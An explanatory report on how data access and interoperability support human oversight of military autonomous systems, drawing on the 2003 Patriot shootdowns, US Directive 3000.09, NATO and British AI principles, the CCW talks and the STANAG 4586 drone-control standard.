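# Data access and interoperability for human oversight of military autonomous systems

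## Why human oversight of military machines depends on data

Armed forces increasingly rely on aircraft, boats, vehicles and missile batteries that do much of their work without direct human control. Human oversight means that the people responsible for such a machine can understand what it is doing, intervene, and check afterwards what it did. This requires data, including positions, sensor readings, system status, orders and logs. Data access means that an authorised person or system can find, obtain and use that data when needed. Interoperability means that separately built systems, or different forces, can exchange data, interpret it the same way and act on it together.

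The problem is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists three American systems with autonomous functions that have been in service for decades: the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system on ships, and the Army's ground-based Patriot, which fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq led to several official inquiries, which describe in some detail what its crews could and could not see.

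### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US aircrew fired on a Patriot battery they believed to be an enemy missile site, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Militaries call such attacks on their own side fratricide.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning on 23 March. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 17,900 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation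 missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, heading straight at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically, but received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

The symbol was wrong because a descending Tornado with a failed transponder met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The software classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, and its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

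Data from outside the battery might have corrected the error. But the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they never saw the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that this picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries (Mode 4) but lacked the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry suspected that the lack of communications links had made the codes harder to get.

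The Tornado's crew also had a data problem. Their transponder was silent, most likely because of a kind of power failure that the cockpit might not display. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew of the fault.

It is debatable how much missing data was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, including firing doctrine, rules of engagement and aircraft routes that ignored the Patriot batteries' positions. Better links would have left most of those factors in place, but they would have given the crew a reason to doubt the symbol when nothing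 else in front of them did.

The second shootdown shows that adding data links does not always prevent mistakes. On 2 April a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery did too. The reports reinforced one another, and the centre ordered two missiles fired. The links carried the data well enough, but nobody had an independent source that could contradict it.

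John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, he writes, commanders put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a track where there was no missile, and the battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers brought "to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires. The interceptor's own seeker then found the jet. The two accounts do not fully agree. The Defense Science Board complained that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

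More broadly, the Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Aegis ships lacked the links and information architecture to share and match their tracks, which people assumed they did routinely. The Army had also trained Patriot operators to trust the software, which suits a heavy missile attack but invites automation bias. But in 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With so many more friendly flights than missiles, knowing where friendly aircraft are is very important.

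Similar gaps appeared in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on friendly F/A-18s in the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account of the investigation in which the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day and its secure communications often lost their connection. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar in the same period. On 4 December 2025, the Navy published its findings on this incident and three others from the same deployment, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

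### Autonomy and the loop

How much a person needs to know, and how fast, depends on which decisions the machine makes. The usual categories come from the US Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, the person who directly monitors or tasks it. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that lets the operator step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and prioritise them and decide when to fire on its own.

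Another vocabulary describes the person's position relative to a decision loop. A human in the loop makes all or most of the key decisions. A human on the loop sets goals, watches the system act and intervenes when necessary. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. Hawley uses "autonomy" only for systems in which people cannot intervene, so a weapon that is autonomous in the Pentagon's sense, which is more common, may not be autonomous in Hawley's.

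The same machine can move between these categories. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Sometimes the category depends on policy. Just Security notes that the maker of the Altius drone markets it as having an operator on the loop, but the company said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

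The distinction determines what happens when an operator receives no data. If a weapon needs permission to fire, the operator can withhold it, but if the weapon fires unless vetoed, the attack goes ahead. US policy does not require a person in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and having one is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. By the British account, people launched the missile that destroyed the Tornado. They had almost nothing to base that decision on except the software's own classification. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and much the same seems true of a crew without independent information.

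### Command and control

Command is the authority and responsibility for an operation, including the power to set the limits within which operators and machines act. Control is directing forces and machines within those limits, hour by hour or second by second. "Command and control", or C2, covers the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders direct forces and learn what those forces are doing.

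One headquarters can command a weapon while another holds the data needed to oversee it. In 2003 the land commander, in Kuwait, had operational command of the US Army's ground-based air defences, while an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence. Liaison staff sat in both. The people who knew where friendly aircraft were flying belonged to a different chain of command from those who commanded the batteries, and the British inquiry's reviewing officer asked for a new review of how the two chains worked together.

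Moving authority upwards does not help unless those receiving it also get the data. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley observes that a ballistic missile attack often leaves too little time to ask for approval. The decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

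### Oversight as a cycle

Oversight is a cycle. The system sends data about what it is doing, and a person interprets the data and decides whether to intervene. An intervention changes what the system does, and new data shows the change. A record of the event lets others check it later.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds a general framework around such a cycle, with the steps monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Recording reasons is part of the decision step. The framework's main distinction is between a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer is the job, along with the AI system that does it, any people who use the system, and the rules they work under. The oversight layer is the people assigned to reduce the risks of that job, along with their tools and organisation. Information flows from the task layer to the oversight layer, and interventions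 flow back. The layers describe roles, so one person can work in both.

For Patriot, the task layer consists of the radar, the classification software, the launchers and the crew who operate them. The crew were also part of the oversight layer whenever they considered whether the software was right, and battalion headquarters had an oversight role too. Under the framework, overseers who monitor a system need to receive relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and an action that is still possible. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the information they needed. According to Central Command, the operators in the F/A-18 case had information but misread it.

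Some oversight takes place over months. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from "systemic" oversight, in which people redesign a system or its procedures after seeing how it behaves, and from compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. The Tornado inquiry led to systemic changes, and two of the recommendations were to create data that had been missing: an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the IFF could fail. The investigators could make these recommendations because they had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements.

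The framework comes from civilian work. Its developers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, where no enemy is jamming the communications link or feeding the sensors decoys. They also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI systems interact, as they increasingly do in drone operations.

### Four levels of interoperability

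For the cycle to work, data has to pass between systems that different firms built for different forces. This exchange can fail at four levels. Suppose a drone has to send its altitude to a control station, the equipment and software an operator uses to monitor it and assign it tasks.

| Level | What the two sides need | How it fails when everything below it works |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | A working link | The radios use different frequencies. Nothing arrives. |
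| Message format | The same layout for the data | The message arrives, but the station's software cannot find the altitude in it. |
| Shared meaning | The same understanding of each value | The station extracts the number 300. The drone's maker meant metres above the ground, and the station displays feet above sea level. |
| Agreed procedure | The same rules about who acts, and how | Both sides know that the drone is at 300 metres, in the path of a helicopter. Each operator expects the other to move it. |

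Failures at the upper levels are more dangerous because the screen looks normal. The crew of the Tornado battery could at least know that it lacked a proper connection. The order to bring the launchers "to ready" was sent in plain English over a working link, but the director who gave it and the batteries that received it had different understandings of what would follow. This failure could be classed as one of meaning or of procedure, since the border between them is not sharp. Colonel Tony Behrens, a US Army air defence officer, writes that the American services still struggle to achieve "system, doctrinal and organizational interoperability", and only the first of those is a matter of equipment.

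Designers and buyers settle many of the conditions for human oversight early. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and it wants certification before the contract is awarded. The history of the Patriot missile system supports this argument only in part. Patriot's displays and software were poorly suited to conditions in Iraq, and the Defense Science Board wanted them changed. But procedures are easier to change than interfaces, and after 2003, when Patriot had long been in service, the Army altered its training and added checks to the chain of engagement decisions.

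### A frigate and eight drones

A hypothetical patrol shows how the levels interact in an ordinary operation. The commander of a frigate from country A is patrolling a strait and oversees eight drones, which fly search patterns by themselves and send back what they find. Five belong to A and three to its ally B. One firm built three of A's drones, a second built A's other two, and a third built all of B's. B has placed its drones under the frigate's control for the patrol, but B's headquarters keeps command of them and can change their limits or recall them.

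One of B's drones leaves its search area. The frigate's display shows only a symbol crossing a line. The drone may be following a suspicious boat, it may have lost its navigation signal, or B may have given it a new order. The commander can tell which only if the drone's status data reaches the ship, the ship's software can read the format that B's supplier chose, and B is willing to share its orders. To send the drone back, the commander also needs a link that carries orders to the drone and an agreement, made before the patrol, that B's drone will accept an order from A's ship.

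## What defence policies require operators to see and do

The United States probably has the most detailed public rules on what the operator of an autonomous weapon must be able to see and do. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, binds the whole department and covers weapons from design to use in combat. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to judge each shot. A commander also exercises judgment over the use of force by switching on a defensive gun for one night in one harbour.

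### The duties in Directive 3000.09

The directive requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, so that they can make informed decisions about engaging targets. The directive's example is an interface that clearly shows which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take. In Hawley's account, a misunderstanding about this division of actions helped cause the F/A-18 shootdown. A display that would baffle a newcomer can still comply, because the requirement covers only trained operators, and the services must certify that their operators have been trained.

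The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status", but the directive does not list what counts as status. A narrow reading covers only the condition of the weapon itself, such as its mode, its faults and whether a launcher is ready. A Patriot display could meet that standard without showing the wider picture of the airspace, which the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. The purpose of the clause supports a broader reading, because operators can hardly make an informed decision if their only evidence comes from the weapon's own software. However, the text allows either reading, and a contractor working to a budget has a reason to prefer the narrow one.

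Operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions. Deactivating individual functions rather than the whole system is useful because an operator may want to switch off target selection but keep navigation running so the aircraft can return. The clause does not require a permanent link or the ability to stop an attack at any moment. Operator-supervised weapons must provide that ability by definition, but other autonomous weapons need not. For weapons that use AI, the department's ethical principles also include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

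Another clause requires designers to use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can see into, audit and explain, in proportion to the harm an unintended engagement could cause. These personnel might be operators, maintenance engineers or accident investigators, who have very different needs. The clause does not require a log, and logging practice varies.

The strictest requirement is that weapons complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before it continues. For example, if an operator sends a munition to search a ten-kilometre square for a radar vehicle for twenty minutes, and the vehicle leaves the square, the munition must break off or get a new instruction. To do this, it needs machine-readable limits, a reliable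 clock and position data, and a working link if it is to request an instruction. If the link is down, it must end the engagement. A proposal to replace human control of each engagement with command through preset limits would depend heavily on this requirement.

The directive requires testing to show with "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will keep to its limits, which allows for occasional failures to do so. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission.

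### Who checks

Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

In the first review, the officials verify that the design has the capabilities needed for human judgment and for staying within limits. They do not have to verify until the second review that the interface is understandable, gives feedback on status and has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. By then the display exists, and changing it is expensive. The general wording of the first reviewers' task would still allow them to ask about displays.

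Weapons exempt from the senior review include purely semi-autonomous weapons, and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vessels or deployed drones against objects such as missiles and aircraft. A new Patriot in automatic mode would probably fall into the second group. The requirements for interfaces and limits still apply to exempt weapons, but are checked through the ordinary acquisition process.

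Breaking Defense notes that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. A Pentagon statement implied that no weapon had ever been required to go through the review. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to trigger it, or any that was had received a waiver. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. The review also depends on what officials learn about a weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible policy office, told reporters that a new working group would gather the information senior leaders needed and that the approval requirements had not changed (Breaking Defense, 2023).

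### What changed from the 2012 version

The first version dates from November 2012. A Pentagon official described the 2023 text as "a clarification, not a major change", according to the website of DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme. That is fair for the central rule, which barely changed, and for the definition of an autonomous weapon. The 2012 definition, quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), referred to intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 text has only "an operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change has no practical effect.

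Other edits matter more for data. The 2012 directive required "traceable" feedback on system status, while the 2023 directive requires "transparent" feedback. "Traceable" suggests that someone can follow a status report back to its cause, and "transparent" that the operator can see it plainly. The 2023 directive also adds geographic area and other constraints to a limits clause that had mentioned only time, so a compliant weapon must track its location as well as how long it has been active. In 2012 a weapon could "seek" operator input before continuing. It must now "obtain" that input, so an unanswered request would no longer be enough. The clause on auditable data sources is new.

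The 2023 directive, however, dropped a 2012 rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Under that rule, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon must not start selecting targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The change may be smaller than it looks, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and so normally requires senior review. But officials can now approve behaviour that the 2012 directive prohibited in this class of weapon.

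### Whether the 2023 text is still current

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense, until 3 September to issue the revision and required a review every year after that. As of early December, there is no clear public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text seems to be the latest public version, though it may no longer be in force.

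The memorandum gives conflicting hints about what a revision might look like. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires that AI systems be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it as needed. To do this, an operator needs data from the system and a way to send it orders.

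A week later the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary about the risks of a hurried rewrite. He credited the existing procedures with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area, allow for termination and resist enemy manipulation. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire and whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory, and set a deadline of 26 June for answers. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

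### Drones without weapons and software that recommends targets

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, or any autonomous system that is not a weapon. If the eight drones over the strait carry only cameras, its requirements for status feedback and deactivation do not cover them, even if the frigate fires a missile based on the data they send.

The directive has a similar gap for decision-support software. This software may take in video and positions from many drones, match them with other intelligence, and offer an officer a ranked list of targets. The officer picks one and a guided missile hits it. The directive covers the missile, which counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. But if the software runs on a headquarters computer, it is not a weapon, so the directive does not require anyone to make it understandable or its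 data sources auditable.

Software that finds potential targets and cues them to operators comes under the interface rules if it is built into a semi-autonomous weapon, but may fall outside them if it is a separate program bought under another contract. The data problem can be worse in the separate program, since the officer may be several processing steps away from the original sensor.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for treating the software "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. This change would close the gap, but its boundary would have to be drawn carefully, since maps, weather forecasts and intelligence databases also feed targeting decisions, and senior officials cannot review every update to all of them. Gallego's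 letter is more modest and lists targeting recommendations from decision-support software as a possible cause of friendly fire, alongside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Other rules apply to the software in the meantime. The law of war governs the attack whatever tools the officer used. The Pentagon's ethical principles require its AI to be traceable and governable whether or not it is part of a weapon, and NSPM-11 requires all AI in national security to be controllable. The more concrete clauses about displays, status and switching functions off are missing.

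### NATO and British policy

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use apply to military AI in general, including camera drones and targeting software. The alliance adopted them with its first AI strategy in October 2021 and kept them when it revised the strategy in 2024. The six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

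Of NATO's principles, governability is the most useful for operators. It calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. Under the principle of explainability and traceability, AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". NATO's principles closely resemble the American ethical principles of 2020, but they have no counterpart to the American interface clauses. They do not mention status feedback, and they leave it to the allies to work out what "appropriate interaction" means on a given ship.

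Britain has come closer to issuing instructions. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, sets out how defence organisations are to apply the five ethical principles of the ministry's 2022 AI policy. It covers AI across defence, including in weapons, and makes named senior officers answerable for responsible AI in their organisations. The principle of understanding requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to achieve this. Another principle requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life.

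British policy goes further than the American interface clauses because it calls for understanding of a system's "outputs" as well as feedback on its status. An operator with status feedback may know that a classifier is switched on and working properly but not why it has labelled a fishing boat a threat. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed to understand their system's output.

For weapons, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in identifying, selecting and attacking targets. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Australia's coalition partners use three policy formulations, all based on the same body of law. As a result, a single display can be subject to several national rules at once.

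### The UN text and the Geneva conference

International law might set a common standard. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon. In 2023 its member states asked a group of governmental experts to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group, chaired by the Netherlands, has worked on a draft called the "rolling text" since 2024. In September 2025, 42 countries called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 had done so by September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

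The May 2025 version relied on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's 2023 report had already named some practical means: limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, along with training and instructions for operators. These overlap a good deal with the limits in the American directive. The group adopted its latest report in September 2026. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the disarmament commentator Magnus Løvold (2026) calls this report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia.

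States then met in Geneva from 16 November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. A draft mandate from Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, reported beforehand in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), would have opened negotiations and produced a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen negotiating days in each of the two years. Political support looked strong. On 29 October, 163 countries had backed a UN resolution on the subject, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

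But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In Løvold's account of the last night, supporters of a treaty gave up one element after another. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained an offer to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the draft.

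The conference gave the expert group a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news service Jurist, states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Switzerland, which held the presidency, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules.

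The conference created no new duty for anyone who designs or operates a weapon. It left open whether the instrument will prohibit anything and how much human control it will require. Even a binding protocol would probably be too general to cover displays and data links. An agreed list of limits would still help, because every weapon it covered would have to store those limits in a form its operators could check.

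### From duties to data

None of these policies lists the data that an operator must receive. The table covers the American duties, which are the most specific. The middle column quotes the directive, and the right-hand column is inference about what an operator would need for each duty to have any practical effect.

| Duty | Policy's words | Data needed (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Make the interface understandable | "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform" | Current mode; what the system will do next if nobody acts; time left to intervene |
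| Report status | "transparent feedback on system status" | Position, fuel, weapon state and sensor faults; link state; the age of each report |
| Activate a function | "clear procedures for trained operators" | Current mode; any unmet safety condition; confirmation that the function is on |
| Deactivate a function | "clear procedures for trained operators" | Current mode; link state; confirmation that the system received and carried out the command; any munition already beyond recall |
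| Stay within limits | "timeframe and geographic area" | The limits as the machine holds them; its position and clock, with the likely error; the margin left |
| Stop or ask | "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" | Which limit is at risk; the target; the deadline for a reply; what happens without one |
| Allow audit | "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" | Source and time of each sensor report; software version; the evidence behind a classification |
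| Detect unintended behaviour | "detect and avoid unintended consequences" | The order given, next to what the system is doing |

The entries for deactivation are short, but they cover several steps. When an operator presses a button to stop a drone from searching for targets, the command has to reach the drone, the drone has to accept it, the search has to stop, and a report has to come back. If no report comes back, the operator cannot tell whether the drone stopped searching or never received the command. An interface that turns the icon grey as soon as the operator presses the button is worse than one that shows nothing, because it indicates that the search has stopped when the command has only been sent.

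Several of the inferred entries concern the communications link. The directive's glossary lists degraded communications among the causes of failure, but the interface clauses do not mention the state of the link. Most designers would take "system status" to include it. It is less clear that they would include the age of each report, although a four-minute-old position can look exactly like a current one.

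Almost all of the data in the table comes from the weapon itself. A directive about weapons is therefore likely to leave out the kind of independent source that was missing in both Patriot shootdowns.

### Whether "appropriate" is too loose

An engineer could fairly object that these terms are too vague to build from. "Transparent feedback" has no specified refresh rate, maximum delay or list of fields, so two contractors could both claim to comply even if one's display updated every second and the other's every five minutes. "Appropriate" is even harder to turn into a specification, and it appears in American, NATO and British policy as well as in the UN text. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the US Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment"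 into law. A statute would make the phrase harder to drop if the directive were rewritten, but would not by itself make it more precise.

The United States replies that the looseness is deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the UN expert group, it described "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This flexibility makes good engineering sense, since no single reporting interval would suit both a Patriot battery and an underwater vehicle. A status report every five minutes would have been useless to the Patriot crews of 2003, while a rule requiring an update every second would ban an underwater vehicle that may be out of contact for hours.

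This defence of the directive is convincing, but it moves the problem to whoever writes the specification. The directive seems to acknowledge this, since it requires the under secretary for research to oversee the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, and to work with the chief digital and AI officer on testable requirements for the ethical principles. If those officials do this well, the directive's loose wording does little harm. Outsiders can hardly tell whether they do, because the department discloses little about how it applies the directive.

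Some policy clauses are easier to test than others. A tester can give a weapon a boundary and a time limit, move a target across the boundary, and see whether the weapon breaks off the engagement. A requirement for status feedback can be tested once someone lists the required data fields and the longest acceptable delay. A requirement for human judgment is the hardest to test, because the test must specify who decides, what they decide, how long they have and what they know.

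By some measures, the crew that shot down the Tornado had an appropriate level of judgment, because it made the decision to fire. A stricter specification might have required confirmation from a second, independent source before a launch at any lone track. That rule might have saved the Tornado, but if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, the firing crew could have been killed while waiting for confirmation. Requiring only an "appropriate" level of judgment leaves that choice to the people who design the weapon and write its procedures.

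## NATO and European standards for monitoring and controlling uncrewed systems

STANAG 4586 is NATO's main standard for what a drone's control station sends and receives. It covers the connections between the drone, its control station, and the command systems above that station. A STANAG is a NATO standardization agreement, by which member states agree to apply a standard, with or without reservations.

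NATO wrote in a draft of the agreement's third edition that each country had designed and bought its own drones, with their own radio links, control stations and message formats. A commander who wanted pictures from an ally's drone mostly got them indirectly, after the ally's station had sent them to a separate analysis system. The agreement standardises the interfaces between the parts of these systems rather than having every country buy the same drone. Countries may adopt it "in whole or in part", so two drones that follow it can still differ in what they offer.

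### A status report on its way up

Suppose one of B's drones over the strait reports its altitude to the frigate. The report goes through five steps:

1. The drone's instruments measure the altitude, and its software writes the value in the maker's own format.
2. A vehicle-specific module translates the value into a standard message. The drone's maker usually supplies this module, which can run on the drone, at the control station or partly on each.
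3. A radio terminal on the drone sends the report to a compatible terminal on the ship. If the module runs on the ship, this step comes before the translation.
4. The control station's core software receives the standard message through the "data link interface" and shows the altitude to the operator.
5. The station passes the report to wider command systems through a second standard interface, using NATO's formatted text messages. A command system that cannot read those messages needs a converter of its own.

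The agreement partly standardises what values mean. It defines altitude as height above mean sea level and uses a separate term, "absolute altitude", for height above the ground. If a drone measures its height above the ground, the module must still convert it to altitude by adding the height of the terrain below. A module that skips this step produces a correctly formatted message with the wrong altitude. The error would be close to zero over the strait, so people might not notice it until the drone crossed the coast.

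Some data, such as a mode unique to one type of drone, has no standard message. The control station must therefore be able to show vehicle-specific controls and readings alongside the standard ones. This keeps the data available to operators, but they have to learn each maker's additions. The data probably goes no further than the station, because the second interface carries standard messages. A commander at headquarters may therefore see less than the operator does.

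Stations may use different displays, but all must meet common requirements. The agreement defines three grades of alert. A warning calls for immediate action, a caution for immediate awareness, and an advisory for awareness at some point.

The control station also sets the module's clock to within about ten milliseconds. If the drone's reports include the time of measurement, the station can then calculate how old each one is. The agreement is less precise about how old a report may be. It defines "real time" as having no noticeable delays and "near real time" as having no significant delays, but gives no figure for either.

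### An order on its way down

The frigate's operator sets a new waypoint to send the drone back to its search area. The core software converts the waypoint into a standard message, the module translates that message into an instruction for the drone's autopilot, and the radio link carries it to the drone. The drone's next few position reports show it turning.

The operator needs those reports because the network protocols cannot confirm that the drone has done what the operator asked. The agreement requires stations to support two common internet protocols, TCP and UDP. TCP confirms only that data has arrived, and UDP does not guarantee delivery.

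The agreement assigns the most time-critical parts of flying the drone and running its payload to the module. This makes sense because a drone should not depend on a chain of general-purpose software to stay in the air. As a result, software from B's supplier makes the final translation of every order the frigate gives. If the module turns "hold here" into the wrong autopilot mode, the message will still look correct on the frigate. The order to bring the Patriot launchers "to ready" failed in a similar way, though people rather than software translated it.

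Adding a new type of drone can be laborious because each existing control station may need a new module, which engineers have to integrate and validate. The frigate's eight drones come from three makers, so the ship could need three modules, one of them from an ally's supplier. A drone that directly uses the standard messages needs no module at the station if it and the station have compatible standard radios.

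### The five levels of interoperability

STANAG 4586 describes five levels of access that a station can have to another force's drone. A payload is whatever the drone carries for its mission. Metadata is data about other data, such as when and where an image was taken.

| Level | Access in the Edition 3 draft | What a person with this access can oversee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indirect receipt of sensor data and its metadata | What the drone saw, once somebody else has passed it on |
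| 2 | Direct receipt of sensor data and its metadata | What the sensor sees now, but not why the drone is there |
| 3 | Control and monitoring of the payload | What the camera, radar or weapon is doing, with the power to redirect it or switch it off |
| 4 | Control and monitoring of the drone, except launch and recovery | Where the drone is, what condition it is in and where it is going, with the power to turn it round |
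| 5 | Control and monitoring of launch and recovery | Whether it takes off, and how and where it lands |

In this draft, the levels are independent, so holding a higher one does not include those below it. A station can control the camera without being able to steer the aircraft, and full control requires levels 3, 4 and 5 together.

Levels 3 to 5 include both monitoring and control unless a document limits them to one. With monitoring only, the frigate's commander could watch B's drone leave its search area but would have to telephone B to bring it back. Control only is worse for oversight, because the commander could send the drone an order but would receive no status from it.

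The agreement counts weapons as payload, so level 3 can in principle describe both an ally who may point a camera and an ally who may release a missile. The draft partly addresses this by making level 3 depend on the type and number of payloads aboard. Knowing that a station has level 3 access is therefore of little use without knowing which payload it covers. Level 2 has a similar condition. A station with level 2 access to video may have no access to radar images, and two drones can both offer level 2 in different image formats.

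The levels also apply separately to the two interfaces. An operator on the frigate might have level 4 access to a drone while the headquarters above the frigate has only level 1. The headquarters would then see pictures from the drone some time after the event and depend on the frigate for everything else. The headquarters' level matters more for a commander ashore who is answerable for the drone's conduct.

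The current edition is the fourth, which NATO formally issued on 5 April 2017, according to an August 2026 catalogue of current NATO standards from the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence. The third-edition draft had already changed the second edition's definitions of the levels, and Edition 4 may define them differently again, so a contract that asks for "level 4" should name the edition. Edition 4 has separate documents on validation and conformance testing, which buyers can use to check a maker's claims.

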